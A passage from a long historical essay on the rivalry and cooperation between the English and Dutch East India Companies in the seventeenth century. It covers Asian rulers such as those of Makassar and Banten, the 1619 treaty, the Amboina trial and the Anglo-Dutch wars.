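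The Dutch removed the other buyers from Makassar in stages. Treaties in 1637 and 1655 left the port open. In June 1660 a Dutch fleet destroyed the Portuguese ships off the town and captured one of its forts, and the peace terms gave the Portuguese a year to leave. A second expedition followed in 1666, and in November 1667 Sultan Hasanuddin signed the treaty of Bungaya, which gave the Dutch a monopoly and expelled all other Europeans. He went back to war and lost in 1669. *Spice War*, Mostert's longer study, shows that historians disagree about whether the two sides understood the treaty in the same way.

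The English sold arms to Makassar but seem not to have fought for it. The Dutch had many local allies on Sulawesi. Their Company was the outside power to turn to for peoples who had reason to fear Gowa.

The ruler of Ternate, in the clove islands, had made a similar choice when Dutch ships first came. Mostert writes in *Spice War* that the ruler was very keen on an alliance against the Portuguese and hoped some Dutchmen would stay. Some did, and by the 1650s a later sultan was in Dutch pay.

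### Banten, 1618–1682

Banten's rulers kept both companies in their port for about eighty years. In the 1610s its regent suspended pepper sales when he saw fit, and Dutch and English merchants both called this tyranny. Van Ittersum follows the historian M. A. P. Meilink-Roelofsz, who thought the regent was trying to keep the market fair for all merchants, including many Chinese.

Banten also joined a campaign against the Dutch in which the English Company fought in strength beside Asian rulers. In December 1618 two English fleets met off Java and outnumbered the Dutch. Coen sailed to Ambon for reinforcements, and the English commander Thomas Dale joined the rulers of Jakarta and Banten in besieging the Dutch fort at Jakarta. Coen returned in May 1619, relieved the fort and destroyed the town. The ruler of Jakarta lost his port. The Dutch blockaded Banten, but it kept its independence.

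By the 1650s the Dutch were using their larger supply of cash to press Banten's Sultan Ageng Tirtayasa for an exclusive pepper contract. Ruoss shows how the English Company competed for his favour by recalling merchants whose misconduct might offend him and, in 1663, having Charles II write to him in support of its trade. Ageng did not sign the Dutch contract. His own merchant fleet carried cloth and iron to Manila and brought back Spanish silver from 1663 onwards, and it also sailed to China, India, Persia and the Red Sea. The European companies were therefore both his customers and his competitors in shipping.

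Around 1680 Ageng fell out with his son, Sultan Haji, partly over how to deal with the Dutch, and the quarrel became a civil war. Haji asked the Dutch for soldiers. The English and Danish merchants in Banten seem to have taken Ageng's side, but neither company sent a force to match the Dutch one. In return for Dutch help, Haji gave them a monopoly on the pepper trade, in an agreement that VOI's *Netherlands Officially Monopoly Trade Lada In Banten In Today's History*, an Indonesian news article, dates to 22 August 1682. The other Europeans had to leave. *The Blood of Resistance* (Christanty, 2022) dates Ageng's final defeat to 14 March 1683.

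The example of the imaginary sultan is misleading because it leaves out his relatives. Two armed companies give a ruler two possible buyers, but they also give any rebel prince two possible patrons. Haji could offer the Dutch a monopoly, which his father never would, on terms that suited them both. Before the civil war, attacking Banten would have meant fighting a united and wealthy port. Once the war began, the Dutch could get the monopoly by helping one side.

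The Dutch did not get control of the pepper market. The English moved their buying to Bengkulu on the west coast of Sumatra, where, according to VOI, the people had supported Ageng.

### The merchant and the conqueror at Cochin, 1662–1664

In August 1662 the Dutch sent thirteen ships from Batavia against Cochin, a Portuguese stronghold on the Malabar coast of south-west India. Ruoss finds that, besides defeating the Portuguese, Dutch officers expected to gain control of the coast's pepper and ensure that local rulers kept to their exclusive contracts. Rivalry with the English probably brought the conquest forward. Charles II was marrying a Portuguese princess, and Rijckloff van Goens, the Dutch commander in Ceylon, feared that Portugal would hand the English some of its ports.

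Many local people fought for the Dutch. Portuguese observers saw at least 800 Dutch soldiers and an "infinite number of the Country people", whom van Goens had recruited through three earlier campaigns and alliances with local rulers. For those rulers, the Dutch were an alternative to the Portuguese. Cochin surrendered at the turn of the year.

During the siege the English ship *Hopewell* arrived off Porca, a small port fourteen miles to the south, to load pepper the Company had already contracted for. Dutch warships kept it out for nearly a week. They then stopped the *Leopard*, a royal navy ship sent for the same cargo. The Dutch commander offered to ferry the goods between ship and shore, but the *Leopard*'s captain refused and sailed home without the pepper.

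The dispute reached The Hague in November 1663. Sir George Downing, the English ambassador and also an agent of the English Company, argued that under the law of nations a peaceful trader may enter any port whose ruler is not his enemy. The Company's governor added that taking Cochin gave the Dutch no claim on Porca, which had no garrison and belonged to its own raja. The raja had invited the English more than ten years earlier. Even if he had promised to sell all his pepper to the Dutch, the English argued, that gave the Dutch no power to turn other merchants away.

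Pieter van Dam, replying for the Dutch Company, argued that whoever takes a place by force becomes its lord and may exclude others, and that a besieger may keep out his enemy's friends. He doubted that the English were only merchants, since the *Leopard* had just carried a new Portuguese viceroy to Goa. He also pointed out that the English themselves chased Dutch ships away from Caribbean islands they had seized.

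The English had the better argument about Porca, because the Dutch had never fought its raja. But if the raja was sovereign, he was entitled to grant the Dutch a monopoly, so the most the English could claim was that his contract bound only him. In that case the Dutch could demand redress from him but could not stop an English ship. The English had not always relied on the merchant's right to trade, either. On Run they had defended an exclusive contract by appealing to the sovereignty of James I.

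In March 1664 Downing and van Dam argued for four hours before the States General. Ruoss's account mentions nobody who spoke for the raja. Downing asked whether any excuse remained for stopping the *Leopard*, and van Dam could only answer that he was waiting for the year's letters from Asia. Both sides agreed to discuss rules for the trade, but the English got no ruling on their lost cargoes, and a year later the two countries were at war.

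On the Malabar coast, the Dutch also conquered the port of Cannanore and required ships to carry passes. They stopped shipments of cotton and opium, the main goods that merchants exchanged for Malabar pepper. English merchants at Karwar, further north, expected the Dutch to take the whole pepper trade. They never did, on this coast or elsewhere, partly because of the expense. Van Dam warned his directors that forts and garrisons were consuming the profits, and he proposed opening much of the trade within Asia to private Dutch merchants. The directors shelved the plan in April 1663.

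### Where the choice lasted

| Place | Ruler's own strength | English help against the Dutch | What sole control offered the Dutch | Open to other European buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banda and Run | Divided villages that imported their food | Arms, rice and a small garrison; none in 1621 | Most of the world's nutmeg and mace | Until 1621, with interruptions |
| Makassar | Strong kingdom with hostile neighbours | Arms sales | An end to the main leak in the clove monopoly | Until 1667 |
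| Banten | Rich port with its own fleet; divided from about 1680 | A fleet in 1618–19; no matching force in 1682 | One pepper port among many | Until 1682 |
| Malabar coast | Several small rulers, some allied with the Dutch | Legal protests | A larger share of Indian pepper | Never fully closed |

A ruler's own strength explains much of the difference between Banda and the two larger ports, but not why Makassar, which fought the Dutch repeatedly, closed before Banten did. The reason is probably that the monopoly at Makassar was worth more to the Dutch. An open Makassar threatened their hold on cloves everywhere, so they kept coming back, whereas at Banten they waited until a civil war made the monopoly easy to get. Rulers on the Malabar coast were weaker still, but no single victory there could have closed the pepper trade.

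These cases provide less evidence about whether the rival was ready to fight, because the English so rarely fought. They chose their battles to suit their own trade, which is why Dale's fleet went to Jakarta while Courthope waited on Run. The siege of 1618–19 failed, but the English did not yet have nearly as many ships or as much money as the Dutch Company, so the failure is weak evidence that a committed ally could not have helped. Rulers could count on the English to pay well and sell them guns, but the English usually left when the Dutch attacked in force.

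The sample also overrepresents conflict, because Dutch attacks on ports produced treaties and angry letters, while a ruler who quietly got a better price from two buyers for thirty years left much less evidence. It is hard to tell how much of any gain reached the people who grew the pepper, since in ports like Banten the court collected the duties and did the bargaining.

English, Dutch, Chinese and Indonesian merchants all competed for pepper at Banjarmasin, in southern Borneo, according to Goh's (1969) thesis on the port between 1700 and 1747. Its rulers set their commercial policy largely by political needs, above all their dealings with the Bugis, a seafaring people from Sulawesi who intervened in a civil war in the 1710s. The European buyers mattered to the rulers but were seldom their most pressing problem.

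## Agreements to share the trade

Rulers gained from having both companies in their ports only while the two bid against each other. The companies could have agreed to stop at any time, and they discussed doing so on and off from 1610 to 1685. Their governments ran the talks until the 1620s. From 1654 the directors did more of the negotiating themselves, and historians disagree about how much difference this made.

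### The talks of 1613 and 1615

The Dutch were the first to suggest sharing the trade. In 1610 Noel de Caron, their ambassador in London, proposed that English and Dutch merchants join forces in Virginia and the East Indies. John More, a London lawyer and member of Parliament, thought the proposal had no chance. He wrote that the English feared a partnership on equal terms because "the Art and Industry of their People will wear out ours".

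In 1611 the captain David Middleton came home complaining that merchants in Banda and the Moluccas would not sell to him because of their contracts with the Dutch. His brother Robert went to Amsterdam, hoping the companies could settle the matter between themselves. Ruoss finds that Robert was making progress when his fellow directors in London sent the government a list of damages. James I took up the quarrel as a matter of state, and the companies had no real chance of private talks for another forty years.

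In the spring of 1613 the king received three Dutch directors in London, accompanied by Hugo Grotius, a lawyer and protégé of Oldenbarnevelt. The two delegations met at the house of Sir Thomas Smythe, the English Company's governor, and exchanged written statements in Latin and French. The English argued that the law of nations gave every merchant the right to trade in the East Indies. Grotius could hardly deny this, since he had made the same argument for the Dutch Company against the Portuguese a few years earlier.

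He argued instead that the Dutch had paid for the ships, forts and soldiers that fought the Portuguese and Spanish in Asia, so the English could not expect a share of the trade without paying a share of the cost. If a sack of cloves sells for 20 coins in Europe and freight takes 6, a Dutch merchant who must also recover 5 coins a sack for forts can offer the grower at most 9. An English merchant with no forts to pay for can offer up to 14, while buying in a harbour that Dutch soldiers defend. However, the same soldiers also kept the English out, which weakens the argument.

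James favoured a union, but the Dutch made war with Spain a condition. His commissioners were willing to help defend the islanders and seize some Spanish ships. The Dutch replied that Spain would answer with its full strength and that the English would have to help pay for forts and convoys. James was at peace with Spain, and in 1614 he told his negotiators not to agree to anything that would endanger that peace. He had already written to the States General in May 1613 that the differences could not be settled yet and proposed further talks, according to a summary of the letter in British History Online's *East Indies*.

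Other problems also hindered the talks. Oldenbarnevelt later admitted that he had sent Grotius mainly to explain a Dutch religious controversy to English bishops and theologians, and Grotius spent much of his visit doing so. Van Ittersum thinks the chief English spokesman was badly informed about Asia, and Ruoss replies that both boards were. But the dispute over costs alone would probably have made the talks fail, since it came up again at The Hague in 1615 and Dutch envoys were still repeating Grotius's argument in 1622.

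The Hague talks achieved as little as those in London. Sir Henry Wotton, the English ambassador who ran them, thought the Company's complaints came at a bad time for the alliance and limited discussion of them. In Asia, the Dutch kept collecting contracts. Jan Lam, the commander who took Way, used one to bind leaders from Nera, Way, Run and a fourth island to sell their spices only to the Dutch. World History Commons has a translation of it.

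### The treaty of 1619

By 1618 the companies were fighting each other around Java, and both governments had reasons in Europe to stop the fighting. The Republic's truce with Spain would run out in 1621, and James wanted a closer alliance with the Dutch once the Thirty Years' War began in Germany. Commissioners met in London, and this time they included directors of both companies.

By the middle of May 1619 only the forts remained in dispute. The English Company's minutes on British History Online record that the Dutch had already conceded a third of the spices. The English had one fort, on Run, and their directors resolved to demand the right to build others at Ternate, Motir and Way. A letter of 9 June in British History Online's *East Indies, China and Japan* reports the treaty concluded for twenty years. Its main terms were these:

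- The English Company would have a third of the trade in fine spices and the Dutch Company two thirds. Each would have half of the pepper.
- The companies would work together to bring down purchase prices in Asia, and neither would sell in Europe below an agreed minimum.
- A Council of Defence, with four members from each company, would direct a joint fleet of twenty warships.
- The Dutch would keep their forts and the English would contribute to the cost of them. The companies would share any fort that they captured together.
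- Neither government would charter another company for the trade while the treaty lasted.

Ruoss puts the English share of the pepper at only a third as well, whereas Irwin and MEMOrients' *Empire in the Early 17th-Century Indian Ocean* describe an equal split.

In modern terms, the treaty set up a cartel. It fixed shares, buying prices and selling prices, and it kept new sellers out. It also met Grotius's demand that the English pay for their part of the trade. The English Company had to supply ten warships, half of the joint fleet, and fund them from its short-lived stocks. It brought home only 35 ships in the decade from 1615, so ten warships equalled about three years of returning ships (our arithmetic).

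### How the treaty failed

News of the agreement reached Banten in March 1620. Coen, the Dutch governor-general, wrote to his directors that he could not understand why they had given the English a third of the cloves, nutmeg and mace, when "they have not a grain of sand on the beach" in the places where these grew. Thomas Kerridge, an English merchant from Surat, expected the English to keep the agreement but doubted that the Dutch would.

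Since Coen could not reject the treaty, he made use of it. An older history on ibiblio describes how the Council of Defence agreed in 1620 to blockade Banten. The blockade damaged the port that competed with Batavia and forced the English to live at Batavia, where Coen could watch them. The English soon withdrew from the blockade, but joining it had already damaged their standing with the ruler of Banten, where they had been free to outbid the Dutch.

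The two companies' chiefs at Batavia also agreed that neither would pay more than eight Spanish silver coins for a picul of pepper, about 133 lb. In the imaginary port, this is like the English merchant lowering his offer from eight coins a sack to the Dutchman's six, which costs the sultan 2,000 coins a year. Such a cap holds only if nobody else is buying. Chinese merchants were buying at Banten, so the companies would have needed something like the blockade to enforce it. At five shillings to the coin, the cap comes to £15 per thousand lb (our arithmetic), while Irwin gives the Asian price in 1622 as £19. Either the cap did not hold or other costs made up the difference. A year later the companies had to sign a second agreement to clear up confusion over the first.

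An agreement of April 1621 let the English rent houses from the Dutch Company at Pulicat, on India's south-east coast, but only outside the walls of the Dutch fort. It also banned employees of both companies from trading on their own account in the shared posts. The Dutch Company already forbade such private trade, at least on paper, but the English Company relied on it to make up for how little it could invest itself.

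Joint squadrons cruised against the Portuguese with little coordination. The English complained that Dutch ships left Batavia without telling them and missed agreed meetings. Coen complained that the English never sent the number of ships they had promised. Both complaints were probably justified. Coen had little reason to wait for the English, who could not keep up, and in 1621 he conquered Great Banda with his own forces.

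The two companies then quarrelled over the proceeds. Papers of 1622–23 on British History Online record James I's ruling that the Dutch should get two thirds of the goods from Lonthor, on Great Banda, and the English one third, which was the treaty's ratio for spices. The Dutch merchants offered to return other goods they had taken but refused to pay in Europe. The English Company told the government that its people had suffered "servitude and slavery" under a sovereignty the Dutch had no right to claim.

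The partnership also made it harder for the English to distance themselves from the Dutch. In 1622 Hindu merchants at Ahmadabad, in Gujarat, demanded that the English repay 10,000 silver coins that the Dutch had stolen from them. When the English answered that the Dutch were another nation, they learned that people there believed the companies "were joined as one" and shared whatever they stole. The English merchants spent the following weeks looking for leading traders in Surat who would confirm that the two companies traded separately.

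The treaty had no good way to settle such quarrels. Each side had four votes on the Council of Defence, so it could deadlock. Disputes it could not decide went to Europe, and getting an answer took about two years. Meanwhile the Dutch military advantage grew. The Dutch directors had accepted Coen's plans for an armed trading network, and between 1620 and 1630 they sent at least 23,700 men to Asia, more than half of them soldiers and other military personnel. The English now depended on Dutch goodwill for their third of the spices.

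The governments held talks in 1621 and 1622 to repair the arrangement. Ruoss finds that these produced no formal agreement, though British History Online lists a treaty of fourteen articles, tentatively dated 1623, that confirmed the terms of 1619. The treaty bound the companies to share the Council's expenses equally and not to supply "the natives" with arms. The ban would have ended the arms sales that made the English useful to Banda and Makassar.

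### Amboina, 1623

Under the treaty, English merchants moved into the Dutch-held clove ports on and around Amboina. The historian Alison Games describes in her chapter *From Competition to Conspiracy* how the companies made their traders share houses to encourage trust. Instead, a new kind of conflict arose, over suspected plots.

Early in 1623 Dutch officials came to believe that one of their Japanese soldiers was helping the English to seize the fort. They tortured him and then the English merchants, who confessed. On 9 March they beheaded ten Englishmen, ten Japanese and a man whom the records call Portuguese.

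After the news reached Europe in May 1624, the two companies argued the case in pamphlets that centred on the 1619 treaty. A Dutch tract held that the States General were sovereign on Amboina and that the treaty made the English their tenants, so a plot against the fort was treason, for which Dutch law allowed torture and required death. The English replied that, under the treaty, disputes the Council could not settle had to be referred to Europe. As Ruoss reads the treaty, each company kept authority over its own people, which favours the English on this point.

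The English also argued that the alleged plot was absurd. They asked who would have opened the gates and killed the guard, and how a few merchants could have hoped to win over islanders who had sworn loyalty to the Dutch. For centuries Dutch writers mostly believed there had been a plot, while English writers mostly believed there had been a massacre. *Torture and the Trial*, a page on the historian Adam Clulow's teaching website The Amboyna Conspiracy Trial, says the argument has lasted so long because Isaaq de Bruyn, the official in charge, badly botched the trial and obtained the confessions by torture, including torture by water.

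Clulow has tried to move the debate away from guilt. According to the summary on Barnes & Noble's page for *Amboina, 1623*, real crisis and overpowering fear gave shape to "an imagined plot". In his view, Dutch officials in Asia acted out of fear as much as confidence. Fear explains why men with a large military advantage over the English would believe that a handful of merchants threatened them better than a simple wish to get rid of a competitor does. Clulow's account does not prove that the merchants had never talked of taking the fort. Confessions under torture are close to worthless as evidence either way, and neither side has produced much else that settles the matter.

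The English Company's directors told King James that they had voted to give up the trade unless he protected them, and they asked him to seize Dutch ships in the Channel. James needed the Dutch as allies against Spain, and that June he approved pay for 6,000 soldiers to defend the Republic. *Inventing the Amboyna Massacre*, another of Games's chapters, shows how the alliance restricted even the Company's propaganda. The Company could not print the word "massacre", so it conveyed the idea with pictures of tortured traders and comparisons to Christian martyrs.

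Officers of both companies were still quoting the treaty at each other in 1624 and 1625, but the joint council had stopped working. Ruoss finds that the two boards did not meet or correspond regularly over the next quarter-century. In the late 1640s Dutch officials exchanged hundreds of pages on the future of their trade without mentioning the English once. The English Company found another partner in the Portuguese, and by 1637 the two were sharing information about Dutch fleets. Both companies still opposed newcomers. After Charles I licensed the merchant William Courten's association to trade in Asia, English Company ships seized some of its vessels and Dutch ships seized others.

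### Direct talks, 1654–1685

Ruoss argues that the relationship changed completely in the 1650s. A new group of directors, who had experience trading with the Dutch, took over the English Company and began to copy the Dutch one. After war broke out between the two countries in 1652, the Dutch directors set up a permanent committee to study English policy. When peace came in 1654, both boards asked their governments to let the companies settle their differences without direct supervision, arguing that the merchants understood the trade. To strengthen their case, they described a long history of dealings between the companies. Ruoss thinks they largely invented this history, since the governments had run the earlier conferences.

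The peace treaty sent the claims to commissioners from both countries, with the Protestant Swiss cantons to arbitrate if they failed to agree. The English Company claimed nearly £2.7 million for losses going back to the 1610s. The Dutch Company answered with claims of about £2.9 million. In August 1654 the commissioners awarded the English £85,000, plus £3,615 for the heirs of the men executed on Amboina, and ordered the Dutch to return Run.

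The English got £85,000, about 3 per cent of what they had asked for. At eleven guilders to the pound, the rate the Dutch Company used that year, this was 935,000 guilders, or about a ninth of an average year's sales in the 1650s (our arithmetic). It was a real penalty, but a small one for forty years of disputed seizures. Giving up Run was harder for the Dutch, because a second owner of nutmeg trees could have broken their monopoly. They put off the handover for about ten years, and in 1667 the English surrendered their claim.

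According to Ruoss, the companies came to share a way of arguing as well as a channel for complaints over the following decades. In the dispute over Cochin, each relied on an argument that the other had once used, and they agreed that the question was where a merchant's rights stopped and a conqueror's began.

After the third Anglo-Dutch war, the companies again negotiated common rules for the Asian trade, in 1674 and 1675, as part of the peace settlement. Ruoss describes the outcome as "an Anglo-Dutch regime for Asia" that combined the free merchant with the sovereign conqueror. Any such rules had to settle which ports a company could close by war or by contract, and whether a ruler's promise to one company bound the other. The companies also wanted freedom from their own governments. Ruoss finds that their leaders intervened in state treaties to advance interests that were separate from,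 and sometimes opposed to, those of the Crown and the States General.

Despite the rules, the Dutch had the English expelled from Banten in 1682. The companies negotiated again in 1685, and Ruoss calls these talks both the culmination and the unravelling of the relationship.

Older accounts emphasise rivalry. Israel, in *Competing Cousins*, attributes the three wars of 1652–74 mainly to competition over shipping and trade, which only later gave way to a "snarling alliance". Holden Furber, in *Rival Empires of Trade in the Orient* (1976), says the English gained on the Dutch in the later seventeenth century by reorganising their posts in India and letting employees trade more freely. But Israel, writing with K. N. Chaudhuri, also allows for a long period of coexistence and cooperation before the 1680s, and Furber also describes an "age of partnership", though between Europeans and Asian merchants.

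Ruoss makes a good case that the directors wanted to talk more directly after 1654, and did. But he relies heavily on what they wrote, and in 1654 they had a reason to exaggerate how well they could manage without their governments. The record in Asia fits the older account better, since the Dutch moved against English trade at Cochin, Makassar and Banten after the arbitration. Both accounts can be right if the talks changed how the directors handled quarrels more than they changed what their officers did to cause them.

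### Who gave way, and who paid

The agreements restrained the English Company more than the Dutch. Under the treaty of 1619, the English joined a blockade of their own main pepper port, accepted a ceiling on what they could offer for pepper, and lived in houses the Dutch could enter. They would have done none of this without the treaty. Coen still conquered Banda and built Batavia. The only clear cost to the Dutch was the payment of 1654, which followed a war at sea that had gone badly for the Republic. The English navy probably did more to obtain it than the companies' new willingness to talk.

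Because cooperation largely failed, it did fairly little harm to buyers in Europe. The minimum price should have moved the price of pepper toward the joint-monopoly level, but by 1622 the companies were not even keeping to the treaty's quotas.

Asian rulers and growers fared worse, because the parts of the treaty that hurt them were easier to carry out. A blockade needed only a few ships for a season, while fixing prices in Europe required the companies to trust each other for years. Banten lost trade when the English, its former ally, joined the Dutch in blockading it. On Banda, the treaty gave the English a reason to stand aside while Coen destroyed the society that grew the nutmeg. The king of England afterwards assigned his subjects a third of the goods from Lonthor.

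## Wars between the home states

The English Company collected £85,000 from the Dutch in 1654 because the English navy had just won the First Anglo-Dutch War. In all four wars between the home states, the fleets fought mostly in European waters, thousands of miles from the ports where the companies competed.

### How a war in Europe reached the companies

War threatened the returning ships first. Each company brought home its cargoes for the year in a few ships, which had to pass the enemy's coast at the end of the voyage. In 1665 the Dutch Company sent its return fleet to Bergen, in Norway, to keep it away from the English navy, and the English Company told its ships to sail round Ireland.

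War could cost a company money just by delaying its ships. If a company spends 6 million guilders a year on outgoing ships and silver and sells the returning cargoes for 7.5 million, a war that keeps one return fleet in a foreign port leaves it with nothing to auction that year. It must then borrow 6 million to send the next ships, which costs 240,000 guilders a year at 4 per cent interest. If it sends no ships, no cargo comes back two years later. The Dutch Company was especially exposed because it relied on auction money to service large debts, buy silver and pay dividends. When war approached in 1672, its directors urged the States General to consider the safety of the return fleet at once.

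In Asia both companies carried goods for local merchants and borrowed from them. These merchants preferred the carrier that seemed least likely to lose their cargo, so a company could lose business across a whole region after the capture of a single ship.

News travelled slowly. England declared war in July 1652, but the Dutch merchants at Isfahan, in Persia, did not hear of it until December. The peace of 1654 allowed eighteen months before its terms applied east of the Cape of Good Hope.

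The English navy was stronger in Europe, but the Dutch Company was stronger in Asia. In 1652 Maurice Thomson, a leading English director, warned that the Dutch would "revenge themselves" on "our small force in India". The Dutch directors expected an English fleet in Asia and had their governor at the Cape strengthen his fort. Ruoss points out that the English Company had meanwhile stopped sending ships from London because it doubted they would get through the Channel.

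The table gives the companies' losses to each other, and to each other's navies, in the first three wars, compiled from Ruoss.

| War | English Company ships lost | Dutch Company ships lost | Places lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1652–54 | Four to six, depending on who counted | None in Asia | None |
| 1665–67 | At least three in Asia | Two in European waters | Run (English) |
| 1672–74 | At least seven in Asia | One off western India, three at St Helena, one off the Dutch coast | St Helena (English), for part of 1673 |

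### The war of 1652–54

After an English embassy to The Hague failed in 1651, English privateers (private ships with a licence to attack another country's trade) took 140 Dutch merchant ships. When war followed, the Dutch company's directors allowed their officers in Asia to do the English "all possible harm".

The officers did much less than that. Around the time the Dutch made their first captures near the Persian Gulf, they left alone nine English ships near Surat, the Mughal empire's main port in western India. Mughal and Persian port authorities banned fighting in and around their harbours, and the Dutch wanted better trading terms from both. In most ports the two companies kept trading side by side.

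The Dutch chose their few targets for their effect on trade. In July 1653 they caught the *Dove*, a small English ship, as it passed Batavia on its way back from Makassar. The ship had little value as a prize, but the Dutch were planning to attack Makassar and wanted to stop English merchants from selling arms in the region. They also brought captured English ships and prisoners into Persian Gulf ports, where local merchants would see them.

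English merchants responded by spreading news from Europe, especially of the English victory off Portland in February 1653. By January 1654, merchants at Surat would not send out a richly loaded ship operated by the Dutch Company's own broker until the English gave it a pass. The Mughal governor had to press the English to provide one. English merchants in Persia understood that this protection would last only as long as good news kept coming.

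### The war of 1665–67

The second war began in the Atlantic. In 1662 Charles II had taken the English Company's rights on the West African coast and given them to a new African company, whose most prominent investor was his brother James. An English expedition then overran most of the Dutch West India Company's posts there, and the Dutch admiral Michiel de Ruyter drove the English out. An English fleet took New Netherland, the Dutch colony in North America that became New York. By the time Charles declared war in March 1665, the English had seized more than 200 Dutch merchant ships.

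Neither East India company showed much enthusiasm for the wars. When the Dutch West India Company asked the Dutch East India Company to carry gold home from Africa, the East India directors would consider it only for an enormous fee, payable in gold.

In Asia, the Dutch used the war to settle their old dispute with the English over Run. As soon as news of the war reached Batavia, officials there ordered the governor of Banda to retake the island. His men found an unfortified English lodge with Thomas Harrington, twenty-six other English Company servants and two Javanese from Banten. Harrington surrendered, and the Dutch shipped the party to Batavia, then let them go to Banten.

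On India's south-east coast, Dutch officers tried to hide the war from their crews. The king of Golkonda had invested in English ships, and the English had persuaded him to punish any Dutch violence at his port of Masulipatnam. In western India, the Dutch negotiated with the Mughal governor of Surat for a joint attack on Bombay, which Charles II had acquired through his Portuguese marriage. Charles's officer at Bombay had seized one of the governor's ships, which gave the Dutch an opening, but the attack never took place.

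In 1665 the English navy captured two Dutch ships carrying goods and a year's correspondence from Batavia. The English company's directors had a committee study the letters for information about the trade with Japan.

### Run and New York

The peace talks at Breda in 1667 depended largely on who would keep the island of Run, which the Dutch had promised in 1654 to return but had not. Louis XIV of France, who mediated although he had joined the war on the Dutch side, had proposed in 1665 that England keep New Netherland and the Dutch keep Run. Charles refused. His chief minister, the Earl of Clarendon, told the French ambassador that pamphlets about Amboina had led the public to see Run as compensation for the Englishmen killed there, and that "all England wou'd rise against" a king who gave it up. By June 1667 Louis thought Run was almost the only obstacle to peace.

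The negotiators worked from the rule of *uti possidetis*, under which each side keeps what it holds when the fighting ends. The Dutch could therefore keep Run if they had handed it over after 1654 and reconquered it during the war, but if they had never handed it over, they were still in breach of the earlier treaties. So after years of putting off the transfer, the Dutch side now argued that it had made it. Their evidence came from the Dutch Company's reports from Asia, which did describe an English party on Run before the war.

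The English Company sent three directors to Breda. The king's envoys had orders to push for the return of the island of Run and to defer to the directors on the details. If the Dutch offered something else, such as a share of the nutmeg trade, the envoys were to press the directors to accept it. During the talks, a Dutch fleet raided the English naval base at Chatham, destroyed warships and towed away the flagship. The envoys told the directors that the nation "could not subsist without a peace" and asked them to drop their demands.

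Under the treaty the Dutch kept Run and the English kept New York. The English Company also lost its outstanding claims against the Dutch one. The exchange affected two Dutch companies differently, as the West India Company lost New Netherland while the East India Company kept its nutmeg monopoly.

The Dutch Company sent nobody to Breda. It had lent the States General 330,000 guilders and about twenty ships during the war, and had received an extension of its charter to 1700. The treaty's promise of free trade covered Africa and America but not Asia. Ruoss sees this omission as a success for the Dutch directors, who wanted to keep European diplomacy out of their affairs in Asia. The omission certainly suited them, but calling it their success is an inference. When the English lost their place at Makassar four months later, they had no clause in the treaty to cite against it.

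### The war of 1672–74

Charles II secretly arranged the third war with Louis XIV in the 1670 Treaty of Dover. The English Company had no part in it, and the two companies' boards were still preparing for talks with each other in the months before Charles declared war. The English Company resold more than half of its Asian goods in other European markets, so a general European war was bad for business. Louis invaded the Republic with 120,000 men in 1672, and the Dutch stopped him only by flooding their own farmland.

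Both companies fought harder in Asia than before. The Dutch took at least seven English ships and left a French expedition with only two damaged vessels. The English Company now had armed ships based at two fortified towns, Madras and Bombay, the second of which it had received from the king in 1668. In October 1672 four of its ships captured the *Meijboom*, a large Dutch ship carrying a thousand chests of copper, and the council at Bombay set up a procedure for judging and selling prizes. Van Goens brought seven Dutch warships to Bombay but turned back when he saw its defences.

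In the South Atlantic, four Dutch ships from the Cape captured St Helena, the island where English ships stopped on the way home. An English squadron retook it in 1673 and soon captured three ships from a homeward-bound Dutch fleet that expected a friendly garrison there. By then merchants on both sides were tired of the fighting, and the companies stopped it in Asia before they heard of the peace in Europe.

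The war also ruined the English Company's attempt to trade with Japan, which its directors had planned with the help of the Dutch letters captured in 1665. Their ship *Return* reached Nagasaki in June 1673, the first English ship there in forty-nine years. While its crew waited for permission to trade, a Dutch ship arrived with news of the war. Japan had expelled the Portuguese over Catholic missionary work, and its officials refused the English permission because the English king had married a Portuguese princess and allied with Catholic France. The English state's foreign policy thus checked the English Company, with the Dutch Company needing only to pass on the news.

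England's Parliament refused to pay for more fighting. The peace of February 1674 returned New York to England after the Dutch had recaptured it. A treaty that December let the subjects of each country trade freely with the other's enemies in wartime. It limited contraband, the goods a navy could seize from a neutral ship, to weapons and ammunition, and listed goods that could never count as contraband. Ruoss credits the East India companies' negotiators with much of this treaty.

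### Whether trade rivalry caused the wars

If merchants' quarrels caused the first three Anglo-Dutch wars, a company could use its state's navy against its rival. If the causes were religion, dynastic politics or the ambitions of kings, the states mostly imposed war on the companies.

Jonathan Israel attributes the Anglo-Dutch wars to trade, though he grants that dynastic and religious hostility sometimes played a part. English privateers seized hundreds of Dutch merchant ships before each of the first two wars, which supports his view.

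The historian Steven Pincus instead explains the second war by a belief among Anglican royalists at court and in the City of London that the Dutch were pursuing "universal monarchy", which had come to mean dominating the world through its trade. The English Company as an institution was not eager for war, but some of its directors, including Richard Ford, shared this belief. Ruoss objects that the belief cannot explain how the Company's people behaved. Its merchants in Asia resented the Dutch methods and also wanted to copy them. In 1664 Ford and his colleagues were collecting complaints for an anti-Dutch resolution in Parliament while they negotiated with the Dutch Company over rules for the Asian trade.

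Rommelse (2010), in *The role of mercantilism in Anglo-Dutch political relations, 1650–74*, argues that commerce, politics and diplomacy should be studied together. He sees the Treaty of Breda as the turning point after which mercantilism (the use of state power to win trade from other countries) no longer dominated Anglo-Dutch relations.

Part of this disagreement goes away if we ask about the East India companies instead of trade in general. Trade could cause a war without the English Company having much to do with it, and the Company's role shrank with each war.

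Before the First Anglo-Dutch War, the English Company reissued its Amboina pamphlets and lobbied Parliament. It seems to have agreed privately with Oliver Cromwell, who became ruler of England during the war, that arbitration would follow. Its directors were confident enough to promise the committee compiling their claims 3 per cent of any award. In 1653 Dirck Graswinckel, a lawyer working for the States General, wrote that Amboina was a primary English motive for the war. The Dutch Company's directors made him change the passage because they did not want to be blamed for an expensive war.

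In 1664 the Company added its complaints to a quarrel that others had begun in Africa and America, and in 1672 it was not consulted. This fits Rommelse's turning point fairly well.

The English Company could supply its government with grievances, but it could not make the government fight over them or keep pressing them after a defeat. Its delegates at Breda had influence until the navy lost its ships at Chatham. The Dutch Company's influence lasted longer because the state borrowed from it. But neither company could start or stop a war at will, and both lost sailing seasons to wars they would have preferred to avoid.

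### The war of 1780–84

The home states were allies after 1688, and they did not go to war even when the two companies' forces fought at Chinsurah, in Bengal, in 1759. Knaap and den Heijer (2025) describe the Dutch Company of the 1770s as still the largest European colonial power in Asia in *The Empire's Downfall (1780–1811)*. It stayed neutral towards other Europeans and fought only Asian opponents.

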